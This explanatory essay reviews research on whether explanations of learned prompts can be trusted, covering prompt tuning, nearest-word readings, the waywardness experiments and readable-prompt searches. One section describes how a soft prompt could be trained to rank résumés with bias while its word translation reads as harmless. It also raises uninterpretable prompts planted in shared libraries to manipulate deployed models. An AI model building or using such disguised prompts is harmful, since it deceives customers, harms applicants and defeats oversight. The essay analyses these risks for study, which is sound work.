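# Whether explanations of learned prompts can be trusted for AI reliability and for extracting knowledge from models

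## What a learned prompt is and what an explanation of it claims

A learned prompt is an input to a machine-learning model that an optimisation procedure has found. Like the instructions a person types into a chatbot, it steers a general model towards one task. The procedure develops the prompt by repeatedly correcting it on labelled examples, and the result is often a block of numbers that nobody can read. Several research groups have therefore proposed ways to explain learned prompts in words or pictures. Whether those explanations deserve trust depends on what they claim about the model.

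A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a vector for each token in a table. This vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, is the token's embedding. Everything after the lookup is arithmetic on vectors, and the model's parameters (billions of numbers in a large model) determine what that arithmetic does. Developers usually specialise a model by fine-tuning it, which changes the parameters using examples of the new task and produces a separate full copy of the model for each task. Freezing a model means leaving all its parameters unchanged.

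Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, froze the model, put a few extra vectors in front of the embedded input, and trained only those. This is prompt tuning. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, write its objective in a form equivalent to this:

$$p^{*} = \arg\min_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\,\mathrm{loss}(M(p + x),\, y)\,\big]$$

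Here $M$ is the frozen model, $x$ an input such as a film review, $y$ the right answer, $D$ the set of examples and $p$ the prompt. The plus sign means joining $p$ and the embeddings of $x$ end to end, not adding them. The whole expression stands for the prompt with the lowest average loss, where the loss measures how far the model's output is from the right answer. In each round, the model processes a batch of examples with the current prompt attached. The computer then works backwards through all the frozen layers to calculate how a small change to each number in $p$ would change the loss, and adjusts those numbers to reduce it. Lester and colleagues ran 30,000 rounds per task.

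Prompt tuning trains far fewer parameters than fine-tuning. The largest model tested has 11 billion parameters, while a five-vector prompt for it has only 20,480. On that model, prompt tuning with 100 vectors matched fine-tuning on SuperGLUE, a collection of eight English comprehension tasks, but it did worse than fine-tuning on smaller models.

### Soft, hard and visual prompts

Lester and colleagues use soft prompts, which are vectors that need not match the embedding of any word. *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill, 2026) gives the example of a soft prompt for sorting news stories into sports, business, world and culture. It might begin 0.12, −1.94 and continue for thousands of entries.

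A hard prompt consists of real vocabulary tokens, so a person can print it, but it may still be unreadable. In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) searched for tokens that would get the language model RoBERTa to judge film reviews. The best prompt they found was "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", followed by a blank for the model to fill. RoBERTa classified 91.4% of the test reviews correctly with this prompt, and 85.2% with one the researchers had written by hand, which ended each review with "this movie was" and a blank.

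Visual prompts apply the same idea to images. An image transformer cuts a picture into square patches and turns each patch into an embedding, much as a language model does with tokens. In *Visual Prompt Tuning*, Jia, Tang and colleagues (2022) placed learned vectors alongside the patch embeddings. Fifty vectors of 768 numbers each come to 38,400 numbers, about 0.04% of the 86 million parameters in the model they used as an illustration. Along with the prompt, they trained the classification head, the final layer that turns the model's output into scores for each class, so an explanation of the prompt alone leaves out part of what the system learned.

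Researchers still use learned prompts. Kongsomjit and colleagues list text classification, extracting relations from text, and drug discovery among the applications of soft prompts. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), from Carnegie Mellon University and Apple, reports using soft prompts to find objects in aerial, industrial and medical images when only ten annotated pictures are available. One to three learned vectors per domain scored 14.2 on average, on a 0–100 scale of detection quality. This matched the best setting of LoRA, a popular method that trains small additions to the model's weights. The figures come from single runs, and every method scored close to zero on the dental images. On a robot-control model, soft prompts matched a comparable LoRA baseline on two of three manipulation tasks. Current tools for hard prompts, such as GEPA and DetPO, search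 over wordings, and the better of these two scored 12.5 on the same detection benchmark.

### What explanations are for

None of these uses requires anyone to understand the prompt. *Exploring Interpretability for Visual Prompt Tuning with Cross-Layer Concepts* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, makes the most direct argument for explaining it anyway. It argues that ordinary visual prompts are abstract vectors that give people little insight into how the model decides, which makes it hard to assess whether a system is trustworthy and limits what people can learn from the system's analysis. The paper names healthcare and autonomous driving as fields where this lack of insight does the most harm. Its own method builds each prompt from a region of the image. In its guiding example, a picture of a bird, the explanation should link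 a prompt vector to the concept "bird wing", mark the wing in the picture, and quantify how much the wing contributed to the answer "bird".

The argument about reliability is that explanations can reveal when a model has learned to respond to the wrong features. Wang and colleagues show failure cases in which a concept meant to stand for a bird responds to the surrounding branches, and a "shark" concept responds to the texture of water. They count exposing such failures as a benefit of the method, since a developer can then change the training data or delete the concept.

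Using explanations to discover new knowledge is more ambitious. A model trained on enough data may have learned a regularity that people have missed, and a good explanation would reveal it. Wang and colleagues come closest to this in their analysis of prostate tissue, where the model assigns Gleason grades, a scale of how aggressive a cancer is. The importance score of the regions they identify as glandular vesicles rises steadily from grade 3 to grade 5, reaching about 0.6, while the score for general tissue falls. They find this consistent with what pathologists already believe. The result is encouraging, but it is at best a rediscovery, and they also judged it by its agreement with existing knowledge.

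Retrieving facts with learned prompts is a more modest way of getting knowledge out of a model than discovery in the sense of Wang and colleagues, and the two should be kept separate. Shin and colleagues used learned prompts to retrieve facts about real-world entities. On a standard test of such facts, the model's top answer was right 43.3% of the time, against 34.1% for the best earlier method using a single prompt. The knowledge is in the answers, which anyone can look up, even if the prompt is gibberish. Discovery in Wang and colleagues' sense puts the knowledge in the explanation of the prompt, so it depends on that explanation being right.

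In the bird example, the explanation "it saw the wing" is right only if it meets two conditions. First, "wing" must correctly describe the prompt vector, which means the vector should respond to wings across many pictures and not to something that tends to appear near them. Second, the model must use the information about wings to make its decision. A vector can carry accurate information about wings that the rest of the model ignores, in which case the explanation correctly describes the vector but not the decision. Reliability requires both conditions. Discovery also requires that the pattern the model uses hold in the world and not just in one collection of images.

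The shark example shows that an explanation can be useful for reliability but not for extracting knowledge. If the classifier really does identify sharks by the water, an explanation that reports this fully serves the first purpose, and the developer should welcome it, but it teaches us nothing about sharks.

The branches are harder to interpret. The classifier may rely on branches to identify birds, in which case the explanation has exposed a bias. Or "bird" may be the wrong name for that concept, and the explanation is wrong. The highlighted region looks the same either way. Wang and colleagues give their regions importance scores, which are relevant here, but those scores are part of the explanation and need checking too. A more direct check is to remove the branches from the picture and see whether the classifier's answer changes, which is a form of ablation.

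### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which predates most work on learned prompts, distinguishes two properties of explanations that researchers often confuse. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. An explanation can have either property without the other.

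Their clearest illustration is an invented system that highlights the words that supposedly drove a model's decision. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. People who use it will do better at their task because they will trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and doubt the others. The explanations are therefore useful, and half of them look quite reasonable, but none of them accurately describes how the model decided.

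Jacovi and Goldberg ask the reader to imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible case, because the judge would have been more careful with no explanation.

They draw from this the strict rule that human ratings of an explanation, which measure plausibility, should play no part in evaluating faithfulness. If people could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning, they would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. For learned prompts the rule probably needs a small exception, because a person has to judge whether the patches a vector responds to are wings. But human judgement can only help with the naming. Even if twenty people agree that the highlighted patches are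 wings, their agreement doesn't show whether removing the wings would change the classifier's output.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that calling a model interpretable by construction is a claim, which has to pass the same tests as any explanation added afterwards. This applies to methods that build named concepts into the prompt. But they think it is unproductive to demand perfect faithfulness, because every explanation simplifies, and a determined critic will find inputs on which any method goes wrong. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, on which tasks and for which inputs, and whether that is enough for its purpose.

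### Why accuracy does not settle the question

A sensible description of a task may not accurately describe a prompt that solves it. The formula for prompt tuning contains a model, a prompt, inputs and right answers, but no description or concept. The optimiser keeps whatever lowers the loss. If every shark in the training and test pictures is swimming in visible water, a prompt that steers the model towards fins and one that steers it towards water can earn identical scores. We could tell them apart only by using pictures of another kind, such as a shark on a fishmonger's slab.

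A tougher test is to measure the accuracy a model gets from the description instead of the prompt. Kongsomjit and colleagues trained a model to translate soft prompts into text, then gave that text to the original language model in place of the soft prompt. On average, the text kept 32% of the soft prompt's performance. They take this as evidence that the descriptions are relevant to the task and do not merely sound plausible, which seems fair. But it is still evidence about the task, because nobody has a method for obtaining the true description of a soft prompt. They instead trained their translator to reproduce descriptions of the task that each prompt was meant to solve, so a prompt that relied on a shortcut would have had the same target description.

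Khashabi and colleagues tested the shortcut of reading a soft prompt by translating its vectors into the nearest words. They trained prompts to classify the sentiment of film reviews while forcing each one to resemble an unrelated text, such as instructions for a different task, when translated this way. Across 62 such texts, average accuracy fell from 92.4% to 91.9%. A prompt's maker could therefore give it almost any reading with little loss of accuracy.

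They also describe how this could go wrong in business. A company sells a learned prompt that ranks job applicants' résumés, and the prompt, by design or by accident, marks down members of a minority group. To reassure customers, the company shows them the prompt's translation into words, which is a harmless statement about ranking by merit. A careful customer tests the prompt on a few résumés before buying, but none of them comes from the group in question, so the rankings look fine.

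## Reading a soft prompt as its nearest words

The simplest way to put a soft prompt into words is to replace each of its vectors with the token whose embedding is closest. This nearest-word reading needs no further training. It rests on the guess that, because a soft prompt takes the place of text in the model's input, the optimiser may have found something like text.

Lester and colleagues looked for the tokens closest to each vector in their own prompts, using cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. The neighbours of individual vectors looked sensible. The five closest tokens to one vector were all forms of "technology", and another vector's neighbours were "entirely", "completely", "totally", "altogether" and "100%". Random vectors from the same space showed no such clusters, so Lester and colleagues suggested that prompts learn "word-like"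 representations. That interpretation may be too generous, because words with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings. Any vector that starts at the embedding of "technology" and stays nearby will therefore have these neighbours, whatever else it has learned.

The prompts made little sense as sequences. In the longer ones, several vectors often had the same nearest words. Lester and colleagues suggest this may be because the prompt has more vectors than the task needs, or because it is hard for the model to tie information to a particular position in the prompt.

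Lester and colleagues found some hints that the neighbours carry information about the task. They usually start some of the vectors at the embeddings of the class labels, the words the model should answer with, and those labels were often still among the neighbours after training. The labels may have remained only because the vectors hadn't moved far, but that can't explain why they also appeared, spread over several vectors, when the prompt had started from random numbers. Lester and colleagues think that the prompt stores the possible answers for reference. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, words such as "science" and "engineering" were common among the neighbours, and about 20% of the questions concern nature or science. The prompt may therefore prime the model for scientific material, though they say this needs more investigation. They don't report a direct test, such as deleting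 the science-like vectors and checking whether accuracy falls on the science questions.

### The waywardness experiment

The film-review prompts that Khashabi and colleagues disguised as unrelated texts were part of a test of a broader claim. Their waywardness hypothesis says that the nearest-word reading places almost no limit on what a prompt does. Take any model, any task and any text $t$ of $L$ tokens, even a text that describes a different task. According to the hypothesis, there is a soft prompt $\tilde p$ of $L$ vectors for which

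$$\mathrm{read}(\tilde p) = t \quad\text{and}\quad |\ell(\tilde p) - \ell(p^{*})| < \Delta$$

Here $\ell$ is the average loss on test examples, $p^{*}$ is the best soft prompt of the same length, and $\Delta$ is a small number. The value of $\Delta$ may depend on the model, the task and the length, but the same value has to work for every text of that length, so this is a strong claim.

To find such prompts, they added a second term to the loss used in prompt tuning:

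$$\ell'(p) = \ell(p) + \gamma\,\frac{\lVert p - E(t)\rVert^{2}}{L}, \qquad \gamma = 0.01$$

$E(t)$ stands for the embeddings of the chosen text, so the new term is the average squared distance between each prompt vector and the embedding of the word it should resemble. Setting $\gamma$ to zero gives ordinary prompt tuning. A large $\gamma$ forces the prompt to become the text itself, and accuracy falls. In the paper's experiments, 0.01 was a reasonable compromise for every task and text.

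The experiments used the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Of the 62 target texts, 32 were instructions for unrelated tasks and 30 were random sentences from the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models. The researchers trained a prompt for each text on each of five classification tasks, with three random seeds, for a total of 930 runs. Each prompt had a counterpart of the same length, trained without the extra term. Both started from the embeddings of the target text.

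| Task | Accuracy without the extra term | Accuracy with it | Overlap with the target text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews, 2 classes) | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| SST-5 (film reviews, 5 classes) | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| AGNews (news topics) | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subj (subjective or objective) | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| TREC (type of answer a question needs) | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

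Overlap is an F1 score that measures how many words the reading and the target text share. An overlap of 94% usually means one wrong word. TREC had the lowest overlap, perhaps because effective prompts for it are hard to learn at all.

One five-class film-review prompt scored 50.5%, slightly above the unconstrained average, even though its nearest words exactly matched a line of C++ code. When a reading differed from its target, the changed words were sometimes related to the real task. The target for one news-sorting prompt was an instruction about combining two facts, but its nearest words included "Messi", the footballer's name. In the film-review prompts, "passive sheep" in one target sentence became "terrible sheep". The nearest words can therefore contain hints of the task, much like the class labels that Lester and colleagues saw, but these are only a handful of published examples,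 and nobody could work out the task from "terrible sheep".

When a prompt of only four vectors also had to sort news accurately, overlap stayed below 60%. With 14 or more vectors, the readings were almost perfect and accuracy fell only slightly. Larger models also lost less accuracy. On SST-2, the relative loss was 1.2% for the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and 0.2% for the largest, with 1.5 billion.

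I find the control experiment more telling than any of this, because it tests the case most favourable to reading a soft prompt as its nearest words. Khashabi and colleagues wrote five accurate descriptions of each task and forced the prompts to resemble them. If closeness to a true description helped a prompt work, these prompts should have done better than ones that resembled code or unrelated sentences, but the average relative loss was 1.6% with true descriptions and 1.4% with irrelevant ones.

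### Why many prompts share one reading

Suppose a vocabulary has only two words, A with the embedding (1, 0) and B with the embedding (0, 1). Khashabi and colleagues read a vector as the word whose embedding has the highest dot product with it, calculated by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. The vector (3, 2.9) has a dot product of 3 with A and 2.9 with B, so its reading is A. The vector (3, −5) has dot products of 3 and −5, so its reading is also A, although the two vectors point more than 100 degrees apart. But (2.9, 3), which is only 0.14 away from the first vector, has the reading B.

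The rule depends only on which coordinate is larger, but the frozen model receives both values. If a later layer responds to the second coordinate, it gets 2.9 from one prompt and −5 from the other, so the two "A" prompts can produce quite different answers.

The dot product also favours long vectors. If we add a third word C at (3, 3), the embedding of A has a dot product of 1 with itself and 3 with C, so the rule would read the word A as C. Cosine similarity and ordinary distance avoid this mistake, but not the main problem. Khashabi and colleagues prove that under any true measure of distance, infinitely many vectors share each reading. Their proof uses the distance from a word to its nearest neighbour in the vocabulary. Every vector within half that distance of the word is closer to it than to any other word. In the original two-word example, A and B are 1.41 apart, so everything within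 0.7 of A has the reading A.

They argue that such a small region can contain a good prompt for every task because the network is deep. A prompt enters before the first layer, and each layer can magnify small differences in its input, so a slight shift near a word may greatly change the answer. They support this by noting that keeping the prompt near chosen words reduces accuracy less in larger models. The explanation is plausible, but larger versions of GPT-2 are wider (each embedding contains more numbers) as well as deeper, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of width and depth.

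### What the experiment proves

The result shows that the nearest-word reading does not determine a prompt's behaviour. Someone who sees only the words "write down the conclusion" cannot infer that the prompt makes the model draw conclusions. One pair of prompts with the same reading and different behaviour would prove this, and Khashabi and colleagues produced hundreds.

They go further in places and write that soft prompts "don't relate to the task being solved". This can't be right as stated, because the prompts solve the task and only their nearest-word reading is unrelated to it.

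Khashabi and colleagues got these misleading readings by adding a term to the loss for that purpose, so the experiment also doesn't show that an ordinary soft prompt has a misleading reading. Such readings may almost never arise without the added term. The class labels in Lester and colleagues' prompts are some evidence that ordinary readings aren't pure noise.

The proof concerns rules that assign each vector to its nearest word, so it doesn't rule out other kinds of explanation. It doesn't apply in the same way to a search that considers only real words, or to a description that uses the model's hidden layers, where the difference between (3, 2.9) and (3, −5) may become visible. Khashabi and colleagues leave open whether a better translation exists or whether soft prompts and human language are too different for one.

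### Repetitions on later models

These numbers are out of date, since GPT-2 was released in 2019 and even its largest version is tiny by current standards. But the finding has held up, and later work has narrowed the gap between deliberate and ordinary prompts.

The closest repetition, *Wayward Concepts in Multimodal Models* (Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues, 2025), used images. It studied three systems that take text as input: Stable Diffusion 2.1, which generates pictures; OWL-v2, which locates objects in them; and a version of CLIP, which classifies them. The researchers taught each system 40 visual concepts by optimising the embedding of a new word in a prompt such as "a photo of a ...". Each embedding started from an existing word, the anchor. Instead of a penalty, they set a hard limit on how far the embedding could move, as a fraction of the distance from the anchor to the nearest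 other word. They used ten anchors per concept and four limits, which produced 4,800 embeddings across the three systems.

At a limit of one half, the anchor always remains the new embedding's nearest word. This is the same half-distance that Khashabi and colleagues use in their proof. Performance had already levelled off at that limit. An embedding whose nearest word is "cat" made Stable Diffusion draw a vase. Using an unrelated word as the anchor instead of the concept's name also made no notable difference, which matches the control experiment on GPT-2.

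Trabucco and colleagues looked inside the text encoder, the part of Stable Diffusion that processes the prompt, to see where the change happens. They trained an embedding anchored at "strawberry" to produce sombreros. The system drew sombreros with all 24 layers of the encoder in place, but it drew strawberries when they cut the encoder off after its first few layers. The nearest word was therefore correct in a limited sense, because it described how the early layers treated the vector. The later layers overrode that treatment, and the full system uses only their output to draw the picture.

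They compare these embeddings to adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an input, optimised to make a model give a particular wrong answer. Their evidence includes a test of whether the embeddings work in another model. Using tens of thousands of words that two models share, they fitted a linear map from one model's embeddings to the other's. Ordinary words kept nearly all their performance after this conversion. The learned embeddings lost much of theirs, especially those trained under the tighter limits. If a learned embedding had captured what a sombrero is, as the word does, it should probably have kept working in the other model.

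Trabucco and colleagues still deliberately held their embeddings in place, but Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) did not in *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*. They took a model that had improved at maths, coding or computer tasks through reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). They then trained a 256-vector soft prompt to make the earlier version of that model behave like the improved one, with nothing in the loss to pull the prompt towards a text. Afterwards, they read the prompts of six models by taking the nearest word to each vector.

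In every model, between 84% and 100% of the vectors still had the token they started from as their nearest word. But many vectors had moved far from that token in five of the six models, where the median cosine similarity to it was only 0.25 to 0.34 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). At a similarity of 0.3, only 9% of a vector's squared length lies along the direction of its starting word. The starting token probably remains the nearest because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular, so a vector can move far from its first word without getting close to any other.

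The most striking case is the sixth model, GPT-OSS, whose vectors ended with a cosine similarity of 0.999 to their starting tokens, an angle of less than three degrees. Zhang and colleagues used KL divergence, a standard measure of difference, to compare the prompted model's probabilities for each next token with those of the improved model. The maths prompt closed 2% of the gap between the earlier and the improved model before training, and 86.8% after. So almost all of the prompt's effect came from changes that left its nearest words the same and its directions very nearly the same.

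This waywardness arose without anyone trying to produce it. For these prompts, the nearest words reflect where the optimiser started. This also casts doubt on the more encouraging observations from 2021, since we would expect class labels to persist if starting words usually do. It does not explain the labels that appeared from random starts.

An experiment with a known right answer supports the same conclusion. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* (2026), preliminary work published on a researcher's own website, describes a four-vector prompt for Google's model Gemma 3 4B. The author trained it to reproduce the effect of the written instruction "Be concise", and it closed 97% of the gap in the model's behaviour. Its nearest tokens were "London" and fragments of Bengali, Chinese and Korean that mean "of individuals", "to intimidate" and "became". None was close, with cosine similarities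 of about 0.09. A good translation certainly existed, because the prompt was made from one, but the nearest-word reading did not recover it at all.

*Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) attributes the problem to the large number of dimensions and to the fact that nothing in prompt tuning makes the space between words vary smoothly. It also criticizes most earlier claims about whether soft prompts are interpretable for relying on selected examples. That criticism applies to the technology and sheep clusters, but the figures from Zhang and colleagues are an improvement on selected examples.

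### What the successful prompt was doing

Zhang and colleagues did describe the GPT-OSS prompt in words, but they based the description on the model's output. They looked for the tokens whose probability the prompt changed most. The prompt made "But", "Check" and the question mark more likely, and "So" and "Thus" less likely. The earlier model tended to state an intermediate result and carry on, while the prompted model tended to stop and question it.

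They next tested this description by giving the model a written instruction not to conclude too quickly and to check each intermediate result before moving on. This closed 2.1% of the gap. A longer version closed 1.6%, and a neutral request to read the problem carefully closed 1.1%.

From this they conclude that a soft prompt "does not learn a message that can be put into words". I think the evidence supports a weaker claim. They tried only two checking instructions on one prompt and didn't search for the best wording. Their own account of the prompt's effect is also a message in words, and apparently a good one, even though it fails as a replacement for the prompt. Similarly, an accurate description of what a skilled mathematician does need not make its reader a skilled mathematician. If the same is true here, tests that feed a description back to the model may reject some true descriptions.

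Another of their results suggests why a word-by-word translation was unlikely to work. They blocked parts of the model from using the prompt and measured how much of its benefit remained. When only the answer tokens could draw on the prompt directly, 80% remained. When they also replaced what each answer token took from the prompt at one early layer with the average over all answer tokens, only 28% remained. Different parts of the answer evidently use the same prompt in different ways, so one fixed word per vector leaves out most of what matters. The measurements come from one prompt, and Zhang and colleagues call the finer comparisons tentative.

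### Are soft prompts outside what the model knows?

A more general objection to looking for words in a soft prompt is that the prompt may be unlike any input from the model's training, because the only vectors a language model receives for text in training are the embeddings of real tokens. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) confirms in small demonstrations that such prompts can still be very effective.

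In *Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues (2023) found that soft prompts occupy regions of the embedding space distinct from those that contain natural language. They argue that this undermines the comparison with text. If so, asking which sentence a soft prompt resembles assumes that it works the way sentences do, when it may instead exploit how the model happens to react to inputs that its training never covered. This possibility is the "bug" in the title.

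The Gemma experiment measures how unusual a prompt is inside the model using a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct the model's internal activity on ordinary text from a limited set of features. Activity that the autoencoder reconstructs badly is probably unlike anything text produces. At layer 17, in the middle of the model, the reconstruction error for the "Be concise" prompt was about 50 times the error for random tokens.

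That result seems to support Bailey and colleagues strongly, but others from the same experiment limit their argument. A second prompt, which made the model answer in Spanish, stayed much closer to normal. Training the "concise" prompt inside short sentence frames such as "Be ___" and "You should ___" also brought the error back down towards the level of ordinary text, and the prompt worked as well as before. Soft prompts can therefore fall outside the model's usual range but don't have to, and the training procedure seems to make a difference. The experiment covered only one model and a few target behaviours, so it's hard to say how general this is.

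Trabucco and colleagues found embeddings that lay closer to a real word than any other word did, yet behaved nothing like it. So distance from the vocabulary can't be the whole explanation for why nearest-word readings mislead. A vector may be misleading because it lies far from all words, or because it lies just beside one in a direction that the later layers happen to magnify. Finding the nearest word doesn't reveal either problem.

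*Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) accepts the view that soft prompts exploit the model in an adversarial way, and for that reason proposes using them to help evaluators find out whether a model has worrying capabilities. An evaluator who only wants to know what a model can be made to do doesn't need to read the prompt.

### A harmful prompt with a harmless reading

People who receive a prompt from someone else do have that need. Khashabi and colleagues imagine a biased résumé-ranking prompt that translates into reassuring words about merit. Making one would take very little skill, because it only requires adding their extra term to the training loss. On most of their tasks, that term lowered accuracy by less than 2%, a drop that would give a customer no reason for suspicion. If the trend they saw from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters continues, the drop would be even smaller on today's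 models, though nobody seems to have measured it.

The later results suggest that the same failure is quite likely to happen by accident. Suppose a developer starts a prompt from the embeddings of an honest sentence, "rank these applicants by merit", and then trains it in the ordinary way on past hiring decisions that were biased. If the prompt behaves like those of Zhang and colleagues, most of its vectors will still have their original words as nearest neighbours after training. The developer could then check the prompt, find the sentence almost intact, and sincerely believe that training had not changed its meaning.

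Soft prompts can also do far more than they could in 2022, when Khashabi and colleagues used them to sort film reviews. Zhang and colleagues trained prompts that recovered at least 90% of the improvement a model had gained from reinforcement learning in 22 of 23 comparisons across maths, coding and multi-step computer tasks, although they chose the best version of each prompt on the same tests that they report. They propose libraries of prompts that different parties could train separately and users could join end to end. Bailey and colleagues had already warned that attackers might use prompts nobody can interpret to manipulate a deployed model, and a shared library would be an obvious place to put such prompts.

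Zhang and colleagues acknowledge part of this. They note that freezing the model does not guarantee that a prompt, or a combination of prompts, preserves the model's safety properties, and that their safety test covers only whether the model refuses the right requests. They recommend judging prompts by their behavior, both alone and in combination.

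## Searching for prompts made of readable words

A hard prompt needs no translation, whereas a customer who buys a soft prompt has to trust someone's translation of it. The text of a hard prompt determines its tokens, each token determines one row of the embedding table, and the frozen model receives exactly those rows. Two hard prompts made of the same tokens therefore can't behave differently in the same model, so the waywardness of soft prompts can't arise.

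How a prompt's words affect the model's behaviour remains an open question. Every token of AutoPrompt's "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" is readable, but it is still unclear why this prompt works better on film reviews than a sensible phrase. Using sensible words may not solve the problem, because a search keeps a sentence when it raises the score, and it may do so for reasons that have little to do with what the sentence means.

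### Faithfulness and scrutability

*Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, by Patel, Wang and colleagues at Harvard University, sets out two properties that a readable learned prompt should have. One is faithfulness, which means that the nearest-word text captures the trained prompt. They suggest three measures of faithfulness: the average squared distance between each vector and its nearest token, the change in the model's output scores when the text replaces the vectors, and the corresponding change in task performance.

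All three measures are zero for any hard prompt, because the text is the prompt. AutoPrompt's gibberish is therefore perfectly faithful by this standard. Jacovi and Goldberg asked for an accurate account of how the model reached its output, which none of the three measures assesses.

The other property is scrutability, which means that a person can make sense of the text. Since nobody can put a person inside an optimisation loop, Patel and colleagues use perplexity as a stand-in:

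$$\mathrm{perplexity}(P) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log q(P_i \mid P_1,\dots,P_{i-1})\Big)$$

The prompt's tokens are $P_1$ to $P_L$, and $q$ is the probability that a separate language model, GPT2-XL, assigns to each token given the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50. Ordinary English has low perplexity because it is fairly predictable, while random tokens have very high perplexity.

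But predictable text can be meaningless. Suppose a 15-token prompt repeats one word, with a probability of 1 in 10,000 for the first occurrence and 0.9 for each repetition. Its perplexity is about 2, far lower than that of a normal sentence. An optimiser that can lower perplexity by repeating words will probably do so.

### How PEZ and RLPrompt search

Gradient descent changes vectors in small steps, but a prompt made of words can only change by swapping one token for another. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) introduced PEZ, which addresses this by keeping two versions of the prompt, a soft prompt that accumulates the updates and the real tokens nearest to it. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) describes each round as calculating the gradient at the real tokens but applying the resulting step to the soft prompt.

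A one-dimensional example shows why the running total helps. One word is at 0, another is at 1, and the gradient pushes the prompt towards 1 in steps of 0.1. A method that returns to the nearest word after every step moves to 0.1, goes back to 0, and repeats this forever. PEZ adds up the steps, so after the sixth step the total is 0.6 and the nearest word is the one at 1.

*RLPrompt* (2022) uses reinforcement learning instead. It adds a small trainable network just before the final layer of a frozen language model and uses the combination to generate prompts. Prompts that do well on the task earn a reward, and training makes similar prompts more likely. The reward doesn't depend on whether a prompt makes sense, and the paper concludes that its strong prompts are incoherent.

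Patel and colleagues tried to change that by adding perplexity to the objective, with a weight that controls how much readability matters.

### What happened when readability counted

The researchers did not get as far as adding perplexity to PEZ. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the best soft prompt in five trials reached 62% with the model T5-small. PEZ reached 38%, the same as no prompt, which the researchers took as a sign that PEZ had failed to converge. Its real tokens weren't readable either. In prompts of 5 and 20 tokens, they had higher perplexity than the words nearest to the soft prompts.

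The soft prompt's success is also doubtful. The two accuracies add up to exactly 100%, as they would if T5-small always answered "yes" with the soft prompt and always answered "no" without it. The paper doesn't discuss this possibility, but the nearest words to its 100-token soft prompts fit it well, since "yes" appears repeatedly among fragments of Romanian. If this is right, PEZ failed to find a prompt that only pushed the model towards one answer.

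RLPrompt did converge, and the researchers used it to find prompts that made DistilGPT2, a compressed version of the smallest GPT-2, classify SST-2 film reviews as positive or negative.

| What the search rewarded | Sample with 5 tokens | Accuracy with 5 tokens | Sample with 15 tokens | Accuracy with 15 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | Role Owner Media Widget profoundly | 0.81 | Platform Offline Remote Student Station … | 0.78 |
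| Accuracy, plus low perplexity at a weight of 0.01 | Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely | 0.71 | Site Site Site Manager Manager … | 0.69 |
| Low perplexity only | Site Style Set Style : | 0.50 | Options Info Info Info … | 0.50 |

Patel and colleagues interpret this as a fundamental trade-off between interpretability and performance. The fall in accuracy from 0.81 to 0.71 supports that interpretation, but the fall to 0.50 doesn't, because the optimiser ignored accuracy entirely in that run and 0.50 is what guessing between two classes would give.

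The sample prompts are more discouraging than the accuracies. "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely" is no easier to understand than "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly", although switching to it lowered accuracy by ten points. The words became more common, and for some reason most of them come from computing. With 15 tokens, the search found the repetition trick. The experiment therefore shows a trade-off between accuracy and perplexity, but it never produced a prompt that a person could understand, so it gives little evidence of how much accuracy such a prompt would lose.

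The results were slightly better in a second task, rewriting Yelp reviews in another style. Perplexity fell a good deal while the score for preserving content fell by only about 10%, and words such as "description" replaced odd tokens such as "Ggrated". The individual words were easier to read, but they still didn't form a phrase.

I wouldn't apply these numbers to current systems. T5-small and DistilGPT2 have well under 100 million parameters each, and if a model can't follow instructions, the search can't find a readable instruction that works. PEZ's failure was shown for only one model on one dataset, and researchers still use the method. *AdaBoosting Text Prompts for Vision-Language Models* (2026) re-implements it as a baseline for classifying images. But perplexity is a weak measure of whether a prompt makes sense whatever the model's size, because the weakness comes from the formula.

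### Letting a language model write the candidates

A search can avoid gibberish by considering only text that a language model has written. Singh, Morris and colleagues (2022) did this in *iPrompt*, with the unusual aim of finding a prompt that explains a dataset. They treated a model's accuracy with the prompt as evidence that the explanation is right.

Suppose the data consist of pairs such as "2 5" and "7", or "3 1" and "4". iPrompt gives a language model a few pairs, followed by the words "To compute the output from the input,", and generates several completions. These might include "Combine the numbers", "Return the output" and "Sum in order". iPrompt then attaches each candidate to the examples and measures the probability the model assigns to the correct outputs. It keeps the best few candidates, cuts each off at a random point, and uses the model to generate new endings, so "Sum in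 order" may become "Sum the numbers". It ranks the candidates again and repeats the process until the scores stop improving.

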